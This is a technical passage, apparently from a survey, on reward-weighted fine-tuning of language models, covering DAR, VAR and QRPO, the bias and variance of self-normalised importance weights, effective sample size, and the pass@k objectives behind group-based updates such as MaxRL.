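In the main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on rewards that a larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, assigned to its responses. GPT-4-Turbo compared the trained model's answers with those of the reference model on 1,000 test prompts per task. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method's best checkpoint won, averaged over three runs. RLOO is a policy-gradient method whose baseline for each response is the mean reward of the other responses in the group.

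| Method | Summarising posts | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAR | 98.3% | 92.7% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of several samples | 98.1% | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| RLOO | 80.2% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| PPO | 65.9% | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| DPO with AI preferences on fresh samples | 78.5% | 89.8% | 83.6% |

The method in the table most similar to DAR is fine-tuning on the best sample, which gives one response all the weight. The two methods tie on summaries, although DAR's are much shorter (250 characters against 409). DAR leads by 4.4 points on helpfulness and 1.5 on harmlessness.

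A second experiment started from Qwen2-7B-Instruct and used a reward model trained on human preferences. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the starting model scored 8.40. DAR raised this to 8.53, RLOO to 8.50 and fine-tuning on the best sample to 8.42. The gap between DAR and RLOO is smaller than the reported error on either score.

He and colleagues did not test DAR with normalised weights, so these results do not isolate the effect of dropping Z(x). When they reduced K to 1, performance stayed close to the best. They describe this version as reward-weighted, since a single response has no group from which to compute a baseline.

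### One sum for each prompt

Self-normalised weights cannot work with K = 1, because a single weight divided by itself is 1 whatever the reward. With larger groups, dividing by the group's sum gives every prompt a total weight of one, up to the error from estimating Z(x) with few samples. The model in the loop-and-recursion example would then converge to p = 0.50.

Group normalisation gives every prompt a total weight of one, even if all its responses fail. With four failed responses, each gets a weight of 1/4, and the update trains the model to imitate them. When the samples come from the current model, these gradients cancel on average, but they add noise. A prompt with a trivial gap between good and bad responses also gets the same total weight as a prompt with a large gap.

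Many datasets contain only one response per prompt, so its weight can only be normalised against responses to other prompts. The simplest batch normaliser sums exp(r(x_j,y_j)/β) over all pairs in the batch. Like the shared normaliser in the previous section, it fixes the total weight of the batch but not how that weight is divided between prompts. The same response therefore gets less weight when the other rewards in the batch are higher.

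### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, give each prompt its own normaliser without sampling more responses. Their method, Variational Alignment with Re-weighting (VAR), treats every response in a batch of B pairs as a possible response to x_i. The reward model scores each of them for x_i, π_0 supplies their probabilities, and the estimate is

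Ẑ(x_i) = (1/B) Σ_j π_0(y_j|x_i) exp( r(x_i,y_j)/β )

The program multiplies log π_θ(y_i|x_i) by exp(r(x_i,y_i)/β)/Ẑ(x_i).

An average over samples from π_0(·|x_i) should not contain the factor π_0, because the sampling already accounts for it. The factor belongs in the average only if the y_j are drawn uniformly from the space of all responses. Du and colleagues assume this holds when B is large enough. Even then, the formula estimates Z(x_i) divided by the number of possible responses. That number is the same for every prompt, so it would only rescale the loss.

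The assumption fails badly, because the responses in a batch are fluent answers to particular questions, one written for x_i and the rest for other prompts. A uniform draw from all sequences of 100 tokens would almost certainly be gibberish. Du and colleagues use B = 8.

Dividing the top and bottom of the weight by exp(r(x_i,y_i)/β) shows what follows:

weight_i = B / ( π_0(y_i|x_i) + Σ_{j≠i} π_0(y_j|x_i) exp( (r(x_i,y_j) − r(x_i,y_i))/β ) )

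The reward now appears only in the terms for other prompts' responses. If those responses are almost impossible as answers to x_i, the weight is close to B/π_0(y_i|x_i) and hardly depends on the reward. For example, if an answer to another question is a trillion times less probable than y_i given x_i, it would need a reward about 28β higher to contribute as much to the sum, but an answer to the wrong question will usually score lower.

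An inverse probability remains, and it is enormous for long texts. In a batch of two where y_i is a program of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, the weight of y_i is about 2.5 × 10^30 if the other response is negligible. A longer program of the same quality would have an even larger weight.

The exception is when the other response is short, because the probability of a whole response falls with its length. If the other prompt asks for the capital of France, its response may be the single word "Paris". As a reply to a request for a program, that word might have a probability of one in a million, far above that of any particular 100-token program, so it dominates the sum. With a reward of 1 for the program, 0 for "Paris" and β = 1, the weight of the program drops to about 5.4 million. This weight does depend on the reward, but replacing the other example in the batch has changed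 it by a factor of more than 10^23.

Du and colleagues' published algorithm has no step to prevent this, such as a cap on the weights or a length correction. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens would bring the terms closer together, but the sum would no longer estimate Z(x). Elsewhere they describe the weights as proportional to π_0(y|x) exp(r/β). With the extra factor π_0(y|x) in the numerator, each response's weight would be close to B whenever its own term dominates the sum, and VAR would reduce to ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

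Du and colleagues report that the variance of Ẑ falls sharply between B = 2 and B = 8, and they take this as evidence for the estimate. However, if the response's own term dominates, Ẑ is that term divided by B, so its variance falls sixteenfold even though the other responses contribute nothing. Performance barely depended on B, with Qwen2.5-7B averaging 67.5 on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and reasoning when B = 2, and 68.4 when B = 8.

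VAR nevertheless did well against DPO. Du and colleagues trained models on 8,500 samples from OffsetBias, a preference dataset, and tested them on 8,200 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The same reward model supplied the training weights and these test scores:

| Model | DPO | VAR | Fine-tuning, then DPO | Fine-tuning, then VAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 45.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
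| Llama3.2-3B | 58.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Llama2-13B | 51.6 | 60.6 | 59.2 | 64.1 |

VAR also did better when GPT-4 was the judge. In a test that started from the instruction-tuned Llama3.1-8B, VAR's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers 71 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for DPO's. VAR also trains quickly, taking 37 minutes per epoch for a 3B model, compared with 28 for supervised fine-tuning.

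These comparisons do not show that the reward weights caused the gains. If the rewards mostly cancel, VAR should be compared with supervised fine-tuning on the same responses, but the reward scores do not include that baseline. In the experiments on the four benchmarks, VAR trained only on the highest-rated of four responses to each prompt. That selection uses the ratings before any weighting and could account for much of the improvement on its own.

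### A reward with a known normaliser

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) changes the reward so that Z(x) has an exact value. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, observe that Z(x) depends only on how π_0's rewards are distributed, not on the responses themselves. They replace each reward by its quantile,

q(x,y) = the probability that a response from π_0 to x has a reward of at most r(x,y)

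A response that scores higher than 90 per cent of π_0's responses has a quantile of 0.9.

If rewards vary continuously, so that ties have probability zero, the quantile of a response from π_0 is uniform between 0 and 1. The reason is that a response has a quantile of at most t exactly when it falls in the lowest-scoring fraction t of π_0's responses, which happens with probability t. The normaliser is therefore an integral over a uniform variable:

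Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = [ β exp(t/β) ]₀¹ = β ( exp(1/β) − 1 )

At β = 0.1, the normalising constant is about 2,202 for every prompt. Since it no longer varies between prompts, a weighted log-likelihood with weights exp(q/β) would give all prompts equal influence without dividing by it, even with only one training response per prompt.

QRPO itself uses a different loss, for which the exact value matters more. It takes the formula that expresses the reward through the target and minimises the squared error

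( q(x,y) − β log Z − β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_0(y|x) ) )²

In this regression method, a wrong Z(x) changes the probability that the model should assign to every response to a prompt, whereas in a weighted log-likelihood it only gives the prompt too much or too little weight. Other regression methods estimate Z(x) from the group's average of exp(r/β), but Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples when rewards are normally distributed with unit variance and β = 0.1.

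The exact term also acts as a threshold. Training starts at π_θ = π_0, where the log-ratio is zero, so the loss initially raises the probability of responses with q above β log Z and lowers that of the others. The threshold is 0.77 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01.

The quantiles still have to be estimated from samples, so before training the program draws between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt from π_0 and counts how many score no higher than the training response. With one reference response, the estimate can only be 0 or 1. With 20, its standard error is at most 0.11, which corresponds to an error of 1.1 in the target log-ratio at β = 0.1. This error is moderate compared with those in a direct estimate of Z(x), because a quantile cannot exceed 1.

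The closed form does not hold when rewards tie. If the four programs' rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 were π_0's whole distribution, the quantiles would be 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. At β = 0.25, the true normaliser would be 22.4, but the formula gives 13.4. For rewards with few possible values, Matrenok and colleagues compute the average directly.

They trained 225 models with each of four methods, varying the data, the starting model and the settings. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests passed, the starting model passed 20.9 per cent of tests on average. QRPO raised this to 32.7 per cent, DPO to 30.2, and REBEL, which fits differences in reward between two responses, to 26.1. Fine-tuning on correct solutions lowered it to 18.8. In general chat, QRPO led on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of answers that corrects for length, when training started from a Llama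 model. When training started from Mistral 7B, QRPO was about level with the best alternative. These tests compare the whole method with losses built on pairs, and none of the rivals used group-normalised weights.

Quantiles give the closed form but discard the size of the rewards. They keep only the order of responses to a prompt, so any increasing transformation of the rewards leaves them unchanged. Suppose the rewards run from 0 to 1 on one prompt and from 0.50 to 0.51 on another. With raw rewards and β = 0.1, the best response to the first prompt has e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight of the worst, while the best response to the second has only 1.1 times. With quantiles, the ratio is about 22,000 for both. The target is also equally far from π_0 on every prompt, at a forward KL of about 1.3, however little the rewards differ.

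Matrenok and colleagues allow a further function f of the quantile, with normaliser ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt, to change the shape of the target. If f is the same for all prompts, it cannot restore the differences in scale between them. It also cannot separate responses that beat everything π_0 writes, as some from a stronger model might, because they all have a quantile of 1 and therefore the same target log-ratio, however much better they are. As the model in training improves, more of its responses have a quantile of 1, and Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy between rounds to distinguish them again.

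## Bias and variance of self-normalised weights

Dividing the weights by their sum replaces the unknown Z(x) with an average over K responses. When K is small, this average is often far from Z(x). The error makes the weights noisy and shifts their average towards the sampling policy. Averaging over many prompts during training smooths out the noise but does not remove the shift.

### A ratio of two averages

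For one prompt, let

v(y) = exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

be a response's weight divided by the mean weight. It equals π_β(y|x)/π_0(y|x), so its average over π_0 is one. If μ is the target's average of some function f, there are two ways to estimate μ from K samples:

ordinary: (1/K) Σ_i v_i f_i

self-normalised: Σ_i w_i f_i = [ (1/K) Σ_i v_i f_i ] / [ (1/K) Σ_i v_i ]

Every term of the ordinary estimator has mean μ, so the estimator is unbiased for any K, but computing it requires the value of Z(x). Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, notes that nobody can compute this constant in many problems, which is the usual reason for using the ratio, in which the constant cancels. Quantile rewards are an exception because their normaliser has a closed form.

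The ratio is biased because the expected value of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the expected values. It still converges to μ as K grows because, by the law of large numbers, its numerator converges to μ and its denominator to one. *The Wasserstein cost of Importance Sampling* (2026) gives this argument for targets known only up to a constant.

When K = 1, the only weight is always 1, so the estimator's mean is the average of f under π_0. Its bias is the full difference between that average and the average of f under the target.

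### Bias and variance in large groups

For larger K, a Taylor expansion gives the size of both errors. Subtracting μ from the self-normalised estimator gives

Σ_i w_i f_i − μ = N / (1 + D), with N = (1/K) Σ_i v_i (f_i − μ) and D = (1/K) Σ_i v_i − 1

Both N and D have mean zero and typically shrink like 1/√K. If D is small, 1/(1 + D) is about 1 − D, and the error is about N − ND. The first term averages to zero, so the bias comes from the product. In that product, terms from two different responses also average to zero, because the responses are independent. What remains is

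bias ≈ −(1/K) E[ v² (f − μ) ]

variance ≈ (1/K) E[ v² (f − μ)² ]

where the averages are over π_0. The bias is negative when f is large on heavily weighted responses. A lucky group raises the numerator and the denominator together, so the division takes back part of the gain, while an unlucky group gets no matching correction.

*Looking elsewhere* (Misery, Gravina and colleagues, 2025) derives both formulas for simulations of quantum systems. In one of its cases, the relative bias was about 10 divided by the number of samples. The paper treats this bias as negligible because its simulations use between 1,000 and 10,000 samples. A group of 16 responses is too small to justify the same assumption.

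Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, prove bounds that hold for every K. If f lies between −1 and 1, the bias is at most 12ρ/K and the mean squared error at most 4ρ/K, where

ρ = E[ v² ]

The number ρ is at least 1, and equals 1 only when the target is the same as π_0. The difference ρ − 1 is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

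### When the division reduces the variance

The ordinary estimator's variance is (1/K)(E[v²f²] − μ²). Comparing this with the variance above shows that, for positive μ and large K, self-normalising helps when

E[ v² f ] > μ (1 + ρ) / 2

This holds when f is large enough where the weights are large. The clearest case is a constant f. The self-normalised estimator returns the constant exactly because its weights sum to one, while the ordinary estimator multiplies it by a total weight that varies from group to group. A log-likelihood is close to this case, since long responses may all have values near −69. If the ordinary weights in a group add up to half their expected total, the ordinary estimate is near −35.

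The gradient of the log-likelihood, which is used to update the model, has no such offset, because its average over the model's own responses is zero. While the target is close to the model, μ is therefore close to zero for every component of the gradient, and the two estimators have similar variances in large groups.

### A problem that the model solves one time in ten

Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability 0.1, that the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that β = 0.25. A success then has a raw weight of e⁴, or about 54.6, and a failure has a weight of 1. The normaliser is 0.1 × 54.6 + 0.9 × 1, or about 6.36, and the target puts 5.46/6.36 of its probability on successes, about 0.86. If f is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the self-normalised estimate is the total weight on the group's successes. With s successes, it is

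54.6 s / ( 54.6 s + K − s )

In a group of four, there are no successes 66 per cent of the time, and the estimate is zero. There is exactly one 29 per cent of the time, and it gets a weight of 0.95. Averaging over all the possible groups gives an expected weight of 0.33 on successes, far below 0.86. The same calculation for other group sizes gives:

| K | Groups with no success | Expected weight on successes | Exact bias | Bias from the 1/K formula | Exact variance | Variance from the 1/K formula |
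|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.10 | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.090 | 0.164 |
| 4 | 66% | 0.33 | −0.53 | −0.26 | 0.205 | 0.041 |
| 16 | 19% | 0.70 | −0.16 | −0.06 | 0.114 | 0.010 |
| 64 | 0.1% | 0.84 | −0.020 | −0.016 | 0.0058 | 0.0026 |

At K = 4, the formula gives half the true bias and a fifth of the true variance. At K = 16, it gives less than a tenth of the true variance. The expansion is accurate only when the average weight in the denominator stays close to one. In a group of four, this never happens, because the denominator is 0.16 if every response fails and at least 2.26 otherwise.

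Groups without a success cause almost all of the bias. At K = 4 they contribute −0.56, which the other groups offset slightly because they overshoot, putting a weight of 0.95 or more on successes. The probability that a group has no success is 0.9^K, which falls below 1 per cent at K = 44. This decline is exponential, so no term proportional to 1/K can reproduce it. The bounds of Agapiou and colleagues hold at every K but are loose. Here ρ is 7.39, so the bound on the bias at K = 64 is 1.39, about 70 times the actual bias.

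The ordinary estimator has no bias, but it is less accurate here. With K = 4, it estimates the target's success probability as zero in 66 per cent of groups and as at least 2.15, which is impossible for a probability, in the rest. These estimates average to exactly 0.86, the true value, but their mean squared error is 1.66. The self-normalised estimator's is 0.49, including the contribution from its bias.

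The comparison reverses for the target's failure probability, 0.14, where the ordinary estimator has the lower variance. In large groups, its variance is 6.6/K for the success probability but only 0.002/K for the failure probability, because failures are common and carry small weights, so their average hardly fluctuates. The self-normalised estimates of success and failure always add up to one, so they have the same variance, 0.16/K. Dividing by the sum of the weights carries the noise from the rare, heavily weighted responses into the weights of all the others.

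### Effective sample size

With real prompts, nobody knows the success probability in advance, so practitioners judge the weights by how evenly they are spread. Suppose for a moment that the weights were fixed numbers and that the values f(y_i) were independent with variance σ². The weighted average would then have a variance of σ² Σ_i w_i², while a plain average of n draws has a variance of σ²/n. The two are equal when

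n = 1 / Σ_i w_i² = ( Σ_i exp(r_i/β) )² / Σ_i exp(r_i/β)²

which is the *effective sample size*. For the four programs with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 and β = 1, the raw weights sum to 6.367 and their squares to 12.107, so the effective sample size is 6.367²/12.107, or about 3.35.

The effective sample size ranges from 1, when one response has all the weight, to K, when all the weights are equal. If k responses share the weight equally and the rest have none, it is k. *Effective Sample Size for Importance Sampling based on discrepancy measures* (Martino, Elvira and Louzada, 2016) relates it to the Euclidean distance between the weights and a uniform distribution. It is the inverse of 1/K + Σ_i (w_i − 1/K)², where the sum is the square of that distance. As K grows, it approaches K/ρ, which connects it to the error bounds above.

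The assumption behind the derivation is false for rewards, because the weight of a response depends on its reward and f usually does too. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) trace the formula to work by Kong in 1992. They conclude that its derivation makes so many assumptions and approximations that the formula can hardly be considered even a reasonable approximation.

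The success-probability example shows that the formula can be misleading. A group of four failures has equal weights and so an effective sample size of 4, the maximum, but its estimate of the target's success probability is off by 0.86. Replacing one failure with a success cuts the error to 0.09 but lowers the effective sample size to 1.1. In larger groups, the formula can understate the estimate's accuracy. At K = 64, K/ρ is about 9, but the self-normalised estimate is as accurate as one from about 20 direct draws from the target.

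Weights can also look balanced when samples are repeated. Mousavi and Elvira (2026), in *Beyond Effective Sample Size*, consider methods that draw from several proposal distributions at once. They find that this can happen when many of the distributions cover the same region, and propose counting distinct proposals separately. A similar problem can arise within a group of responses, since three copies of the same program count as three samples.

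### The sample size that a target requires

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that, under a condition that often holds in large systems, accurate estimation takes about

K ≈ exp( KL(π_β, π_0) )

samples. This number is both necessary and sufficient, up to a margin. The KL divergence from the target to π_0 is the target's average of log v. If log v varies little between the target's responses, nearly all of them have v close to exp(KL). The sampling policy then writes such responses exp(KL) times less often than the target does, and it takes about that many attempts to see one.

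For example, suppose π_0 writes 100 tokens, each independently A or B with probability one half, and the reward is the number of As. At β = 1.18, the target also chooses each token independently, with probability 0.7 of A. Chatterjee and Diaconis use an equivalent pair of binomial distributions. The KL divergence is 8.23, so the required sample size is about 3,700. The standard deviation of log v under the target is 3.9, which makes this figure uncertain by a factor of about 50 in either direction.

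A much smaller group gives an estimate that is biased as well as noisy. With K = 16, more than 99 per cent of groups contain no response with over 66 As. In those groups, the self-normalised weights put all of the target's probability on responses with 66 As or fewer, although the true figure is about 22 per cent. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a general version of this result. When K is far below exp(KL), there is a function whose self-normalised estimate is almost always exactly 1, whatever its true average.

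Judging by variance gives a far larger number. Each token contributes a factor of 1.16 to ρ, so ρ for the whole response is 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million. Agapiou and colleagues prove that ρ is always at least exp(KL) and that it grows exponentially with the number of such independent components. Here, responses with about 84 As dominate ρ, but that many As occur in only about one in a thousand responses from the target. Missing these responses therefore does little harm to most estimates, even though it greatly affects the variance.

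The gap between the two criteria has no limit. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes a case in which the ordinary estimator's mean squared error is infinite but the KL criterion still applies. The guaranteed error then shrinks like K^(−1/4), more slowly than the usual standard error, which shrinks like K^(−1/2). By contrast, *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) proves both sufficient and necessary sample sizes in terms of ρ for bounded functions. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) reconciles these results by showing that the required sample size depends on the class of functions to estimate, with broader classes needing more samples.

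For the problem that the model solves one time in ten, exp(KL) is 4.9, yet 59 per cent of groups of five samples contain no success. The condition on log v fails here because log v takes only two values, 2.15 for successes and −1.85 for failures. Its standard deviation of 1.4 raises the upper end of the range to about 20 samples. For short problems with pass-or-fail rewards, exp(KL) is therefore only a rough guide to the number of samples needed.

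### Estimating the divergence from the weights

The KL divergence itself depends on Z(x), but the self-normalised weights provide an estimate,

D̂ = Σ_i w_i log( K w_i )

which is the KL divergence from the weights to a uniform distribution over the group. For the four programs at β = 1, it is 0.092. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* uses K/exp(D̂) as an alternative effective sample size, which comes to 3.65 for the same group.

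Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (October 2026) proved in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that the average of D̂ exceeds the true divergence by less than log 2, or 0.69, at any sample size. Earlier finite-sample bounds required limits on the weights or their higher moments, but this one requires only a finite KL divergence and distributions that cover the same responses. An exhaustive search by Phan and colleagues suggests that the largest possible excess may be nearer 0.15.

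Their second theorem concerns a response drawn from the group with probabilities w_i, a procedure called *soft best-of-N sampling*. If π_K is the distribution of that response over all possible groups, then

KL(π_K, π_0) ≤ min( E[D̂], KL(π_β, π_0) )

A finite group can therefore never carry this distribution further from π_0 than the target is. The success-probability example at K = 4 shows the sizes involved:

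| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| KL from the resampled distribution to π_0 | 0.19 |
| Average of D̂ | 0.36 |
| KL from the target to π_0 | 1.58 |
| Earlier bound from the range of the rewards alone | 1.33 |

The last row uses a formula that Phan and colleagues attribute to Aminian and colleagues (2026). As K grows, the formula's value rises to the reward range divided by β, which is 4 here, although the true divergence never exceeds 1.58. In tests with eight possible outputs, Phan and colleagues computed the resampled distribution's divergence from π_0 exactly and estimated the average of D̂ from 50,000 simulated groups, and the two values stayed close. In their examples, about 16 repeated groups gave a reliable upper bound.

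These theorems bound how far the resampled distribution moves, but they do not show that it has come close to the target. In the table, D̂ averages less than a quarter of the target's divergence. D̂ also cannot be used to detect when a group is too small. It never exceeds log K, so the sample size it implies, exp(D̂), never exceeds the number of samples already drawn.

Variance estimates have a similar flaw. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a common test, which stops sampling when the ordinary estimator's estimated variance is small, will probably stop by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, even though hard problems can require arbitrarily more samples. The theorem shows the flaw only in principle, since its sample size for a tolerance of 0.1 is about 10^303. They suspect that self-normalised versions of the test have the same problem but do not have a proof. In a simulation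 of the binomial example, the estimated error stayed small while the real error was large.

They propose averaging the largest self-normalised weight over repeated groups instead, and accepting the sample size when the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. The largest of K weights is at least 1/K, so no group smaller than 100 can pass at that threshold. They also give an example where this test fails. Suppose π_0 chooses uniformly among a million responses, and the target puts half of its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. Nearly every group of a thousand samples misses that one response, so its weights are all equal. The largest weight is then 0.001 and the effective sample size is 1,000, even though the group misses half of the target's probability.

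### Larger groups and better estimators

Sampling more responses per prompt is the most direct remedy. Generation compute grows in proportion to K, so with fixed compute, larger groups mean fewer prompts. Suppose each update is limited to 1,024 responses and every prompt is like the one-in-ten problem. With 256 groups of four, the average weight on successes has a standard deviation of 0.028 and a bias of −0.53. With 64 groups of 16, the standard deviation rises to 0.042 but the bias falls to −0.16. The larger groups are clearly better here if the aim is to match the target.

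Truncation caps the weights to reduce their variance, as in the advantage-weighted methods described earlier. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) surveys this and other transformations of the weights. In the example, capping the raw weight at 20 lowers the variance at K = 4 from 0.205 to 0.176, but also lowers the expected weight on successes from 0.33 to 0.30. Part of this bias remains however large the group is, because the weight on successes converges to 0.69 instead of 0.86.

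Cardoso, Samsonov and colleagues (2022), in *BR-SNIS*, reduce the bias without drawing more samples. Their method splits the samples into rounds. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) sets out the procedure behind it:

1. Start with one response from π_0.
2. Add several fresh responses and compute self-normalised weights over this small set.
3. Choose one response from the set with probability equal to its weight, and carry it into the next round.

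A response with a large weight tends to survive from round to round, so the set eventually contains a response whose distribution is close to the target. The method discards the early rounds and averages the weighted estimates from the later ones. The bias falls exponentially with the number of discarded rounds. Cardoso and colleagues report that the method needs essentially the same computation as ordinary self-normalisation and does not increase the variance.

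However, if each of these rounds adds three fresh responses, a group of 16 allows only five rounds. In addition, any method whose weights are non-negative and sum to one can put weight on successes only if the group contains a success, so its expected weight on them is at most 1 − 0.9^K. At K = 4, this limit is 0.34, and plain self-normalisation already achieves 0.33. At K = 16, the limit is 0.81, still below the target's 0.86. No such method can remove the bias unless K is at least 19.

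Changing the sampling distribution avoids this limit. Owen explains that the ordinary estimator of a non-negative f can in principle have zero variance, if the samples come from a distribution proportional to f times the target. Self-normalised weights can reach zero variance only when f is constant under the target. Their best sampling distribution is proportional to the target times |f − μ|. For the success probability, this means drawing successes and failures equally often, with each kind distributed as it is under π_0. The expected weight on successes at K = 4 would then be 0.79 instead of 0.33. In large groups the variance would be 0.059/K instead of 0.164/K, and no sampling distribution could make it lower.

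Several methods avoid the lower limit on variance by estimating the numerator and denominator from separate samples. Their variance can approach zero, but one of their samplers has to approximate the target closely, which is the original difficulty. Owen's alternative finds the value of μ at which the weighted excess of f above μ equals the weighted shortfall below it. It uses one sampler for each side, and neither has to approximate the target.

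Training a language model adds a further difficulty because it requires estimating a gradient with one component for every parameter. Misery and colleagues point out that minimising the variance would require a separate sampling distribution for each component. They instead use one flattened version of their usual distribution and adjust the flattening during training. This reduced the computation needed by up to a factor of 100 for sharply peaked distributions in quantum chemistry. Language-model training could likewise sample responses from a policy that succeeds more often than π_0. The weights would then also need to include the ratio of π_0's probability to that policy's for each response, and over long texts this ratio can vary far more than the rewards do.

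## The objective that a finite group of samples optimises

The bias in the previous section is measured relative to the reward-tilted target. If the model being trained generates the samples and rewards are pass-or-fail, the average update from a small group of K samples is also the exact gradient of a different objective, which depends on K.

### Two gradients behind the same weights

In both cases, the update is Σ_i w_i ∇log π_θ(y_i|x), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Suppose first that the responses come from a fixed π_0. As shown earlier, the update for a large group then follows the negative gradient of the forward KL from π_β to the model. The target π_β is fixed, so the updates average to zero once the model reaches it.

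Now suppose that the responses come from π_θ. The distribution that supplies the samples depends on θ, and since ∇π_θ = π_θ ∇log π_θ,

∇ E_{y∼π_θ}[ exp(r/β) ] = E_{y∼π_θ}[ exp(r/β) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ]

Dividing both sides by E[exp(r/β)] gives the gradient of a logarithm:

∇ log E_{y∼π_θ}[ exp(r/β) ] = E_{y∼π_θ}[ exp(r/β) ∇log π_θ(y|x) ] / E_{y∼π_θ}[ exp(r/β) ]

Replacing the two averages on the right with averages over the group gives the same weighted sum as before. With fresh samples, the update therefore estimates the gradient of log E[exp(r/β)].

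The two gradients match at the first step, when π_θ still equals π_0, and differ after that. In the example with four possible programs and β = 1, both initially move the best program's probability from 0.25 towards 0.43. With samples from π_0, the target stays at 0.43 and the gradient is zero once the model reaches it. Fresh samples from π_θ make the target rise as the model changes, as in the repeated rounds described earlier, so the gradient reaches zero only when every program the model still writes has the same reward.

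Multiplying log E[exp(r/β)] by β puts it on the scale of the reward. It then approaches the mean reward as β grows and the highest possible reward as β approaches zero. In between, it favours risk. If the reward is the fraction of two tests passed, a policy that always passes one test has a mean reward of 0.5, and so does a policy that passes both tests half the time and neither otherwise. At β = 0.25, the objective is 0.5 for the first policy and 0.83 for the second.

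Economists and control theorists have used this exponential utility for decades. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to reasoning models. Its algorithm, RS-GRPO, subtracts 1/K from each self-normalised weight, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. The rest of the pipeline is the same as in GRPO.

Jiang and colleagues were concerned about models that start out strongly favouring a mediocre answer. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.6 and a worthless answer 0, and a model chooses them 1, 90 and 9 per cent of the time respectively. If each answer has its own parameter in a softmax, an exact gradient step on mean reward makes the best answer less likely, because the mediocre answer is also above average and its parameter increases much more. A step on the risk-seeking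 objective at temperature β = 0.25 makes the best answer more likely. They prove that a low enough temperature always makes the best answer more likely, but that lowering it further eventually makes the improvement smaller. Their proof uses the exact gradient, which includes answers too rare to appear in a small group.

### From pass-or-fail rewards to log p

Let the reward be 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability that the model answers the prompt correctly. In a group with s successes, each success has the weight

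exp(1/β) / ( s exp(1/β) + K − s )

As β goes to zero, the weight of each success tends to 1/s and the weight of each failure tends to zero, so the update becomes a plain average of ∇log π_θ over the successful responses. The objective also simplifies, because E[exp(r/β)] = 1 + p(exp(1/β) − 1) and the gradient of its logarithm tends to the gradient of log p. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves this limit for averages over many prompts.

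With a finite group, the average over successes has a different expected value. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, identify the objective that it does optimise. They start from the series

log p = − Σ_{k≥1} (1 − p)^k / k

Here (1 − p)^k is the probability that k samples all fail. Its complement is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. Differentiating term by term gives

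∇log p = Σ_{k≥1} (1/k) ∇pass@k

The first term alone is ∇p, the gradient of the mean reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning is thus a first-order approximation to maximising log p.

The proof for a finite group takes two steps. If the group contains at least one success, the successes are independent draws from the model's correct responses, and the average of ∇log π_θ over correct responses is ∇log p, or ∇p/p. If it contains none, Tajwar and colleagues set the update to zero. A group has at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so the expected update is

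( 1 − (1 − p)^K ) ∇p / p = Σ_{k=1}^{K} (1 − p)^{k−1} ∇p = Σ_{k=1}^{K} (1/k) ∇pass@k

The middle expression is a geometric series, and the last step uses ∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^{k−1} ∇p. The average over successes is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the series cut off after K terms, but a biased estimate of the gradient of log p.

For K = 2, the probability of at least one success is p² + 2p(1 − p) = p(2 − p), and multiplying by ∇p/p gives (2 − p)∇p. Since pass@1 is p and pass@2 is 2p − p², adding the gradient of pass@1 to half the gradient of pass@2 gives ∇p + (1 − p)∇p, which is the same result. For a problem that the model solves one time in ten, this is 1.9∇p, while the gradient of log p is 10∇p.

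Increasing the group size K reduces noise in the estimate, as it does in ordinary policy-gradient training, but here it also changes the objective from mean reward at K = 1 towards log p.

Self-normalised weights differ from this scheme only in that a group without a success still trains the model to imitate its failures. Such groups occur with probability (1 − p)^K, and the average of ∇log π_θ over failures is −∇p/(1 − p), so they contribute −(1 − p)^{K−1} ∇p. This cancels the last term of the series and leaves K − 1 terms. Tajwar and colleagues prove the same result for the practical version of their algorithm, MaxRL, which subtracts 1/K from each weight and skips groups without a success. For K = 2, the one remaining term is ∇p, the gradient of ordinary reinforcement learning.

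### The function of the success probability that each update climbs

In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) give a general formula for pass-or-fail rewards. They consider updates that average Z_i ∇log π_θ(y_i|x) over the group, where Z_i depends only on whether response i is correct and on how many of the others are. Let S be the number of successes among the other K − 1 responses, b_S the value of Z_i for a correct response and a_S its value for a wrong one. The expected update is then the gradient of h(p), where

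h′(p) = E[ b_S − a_S ]

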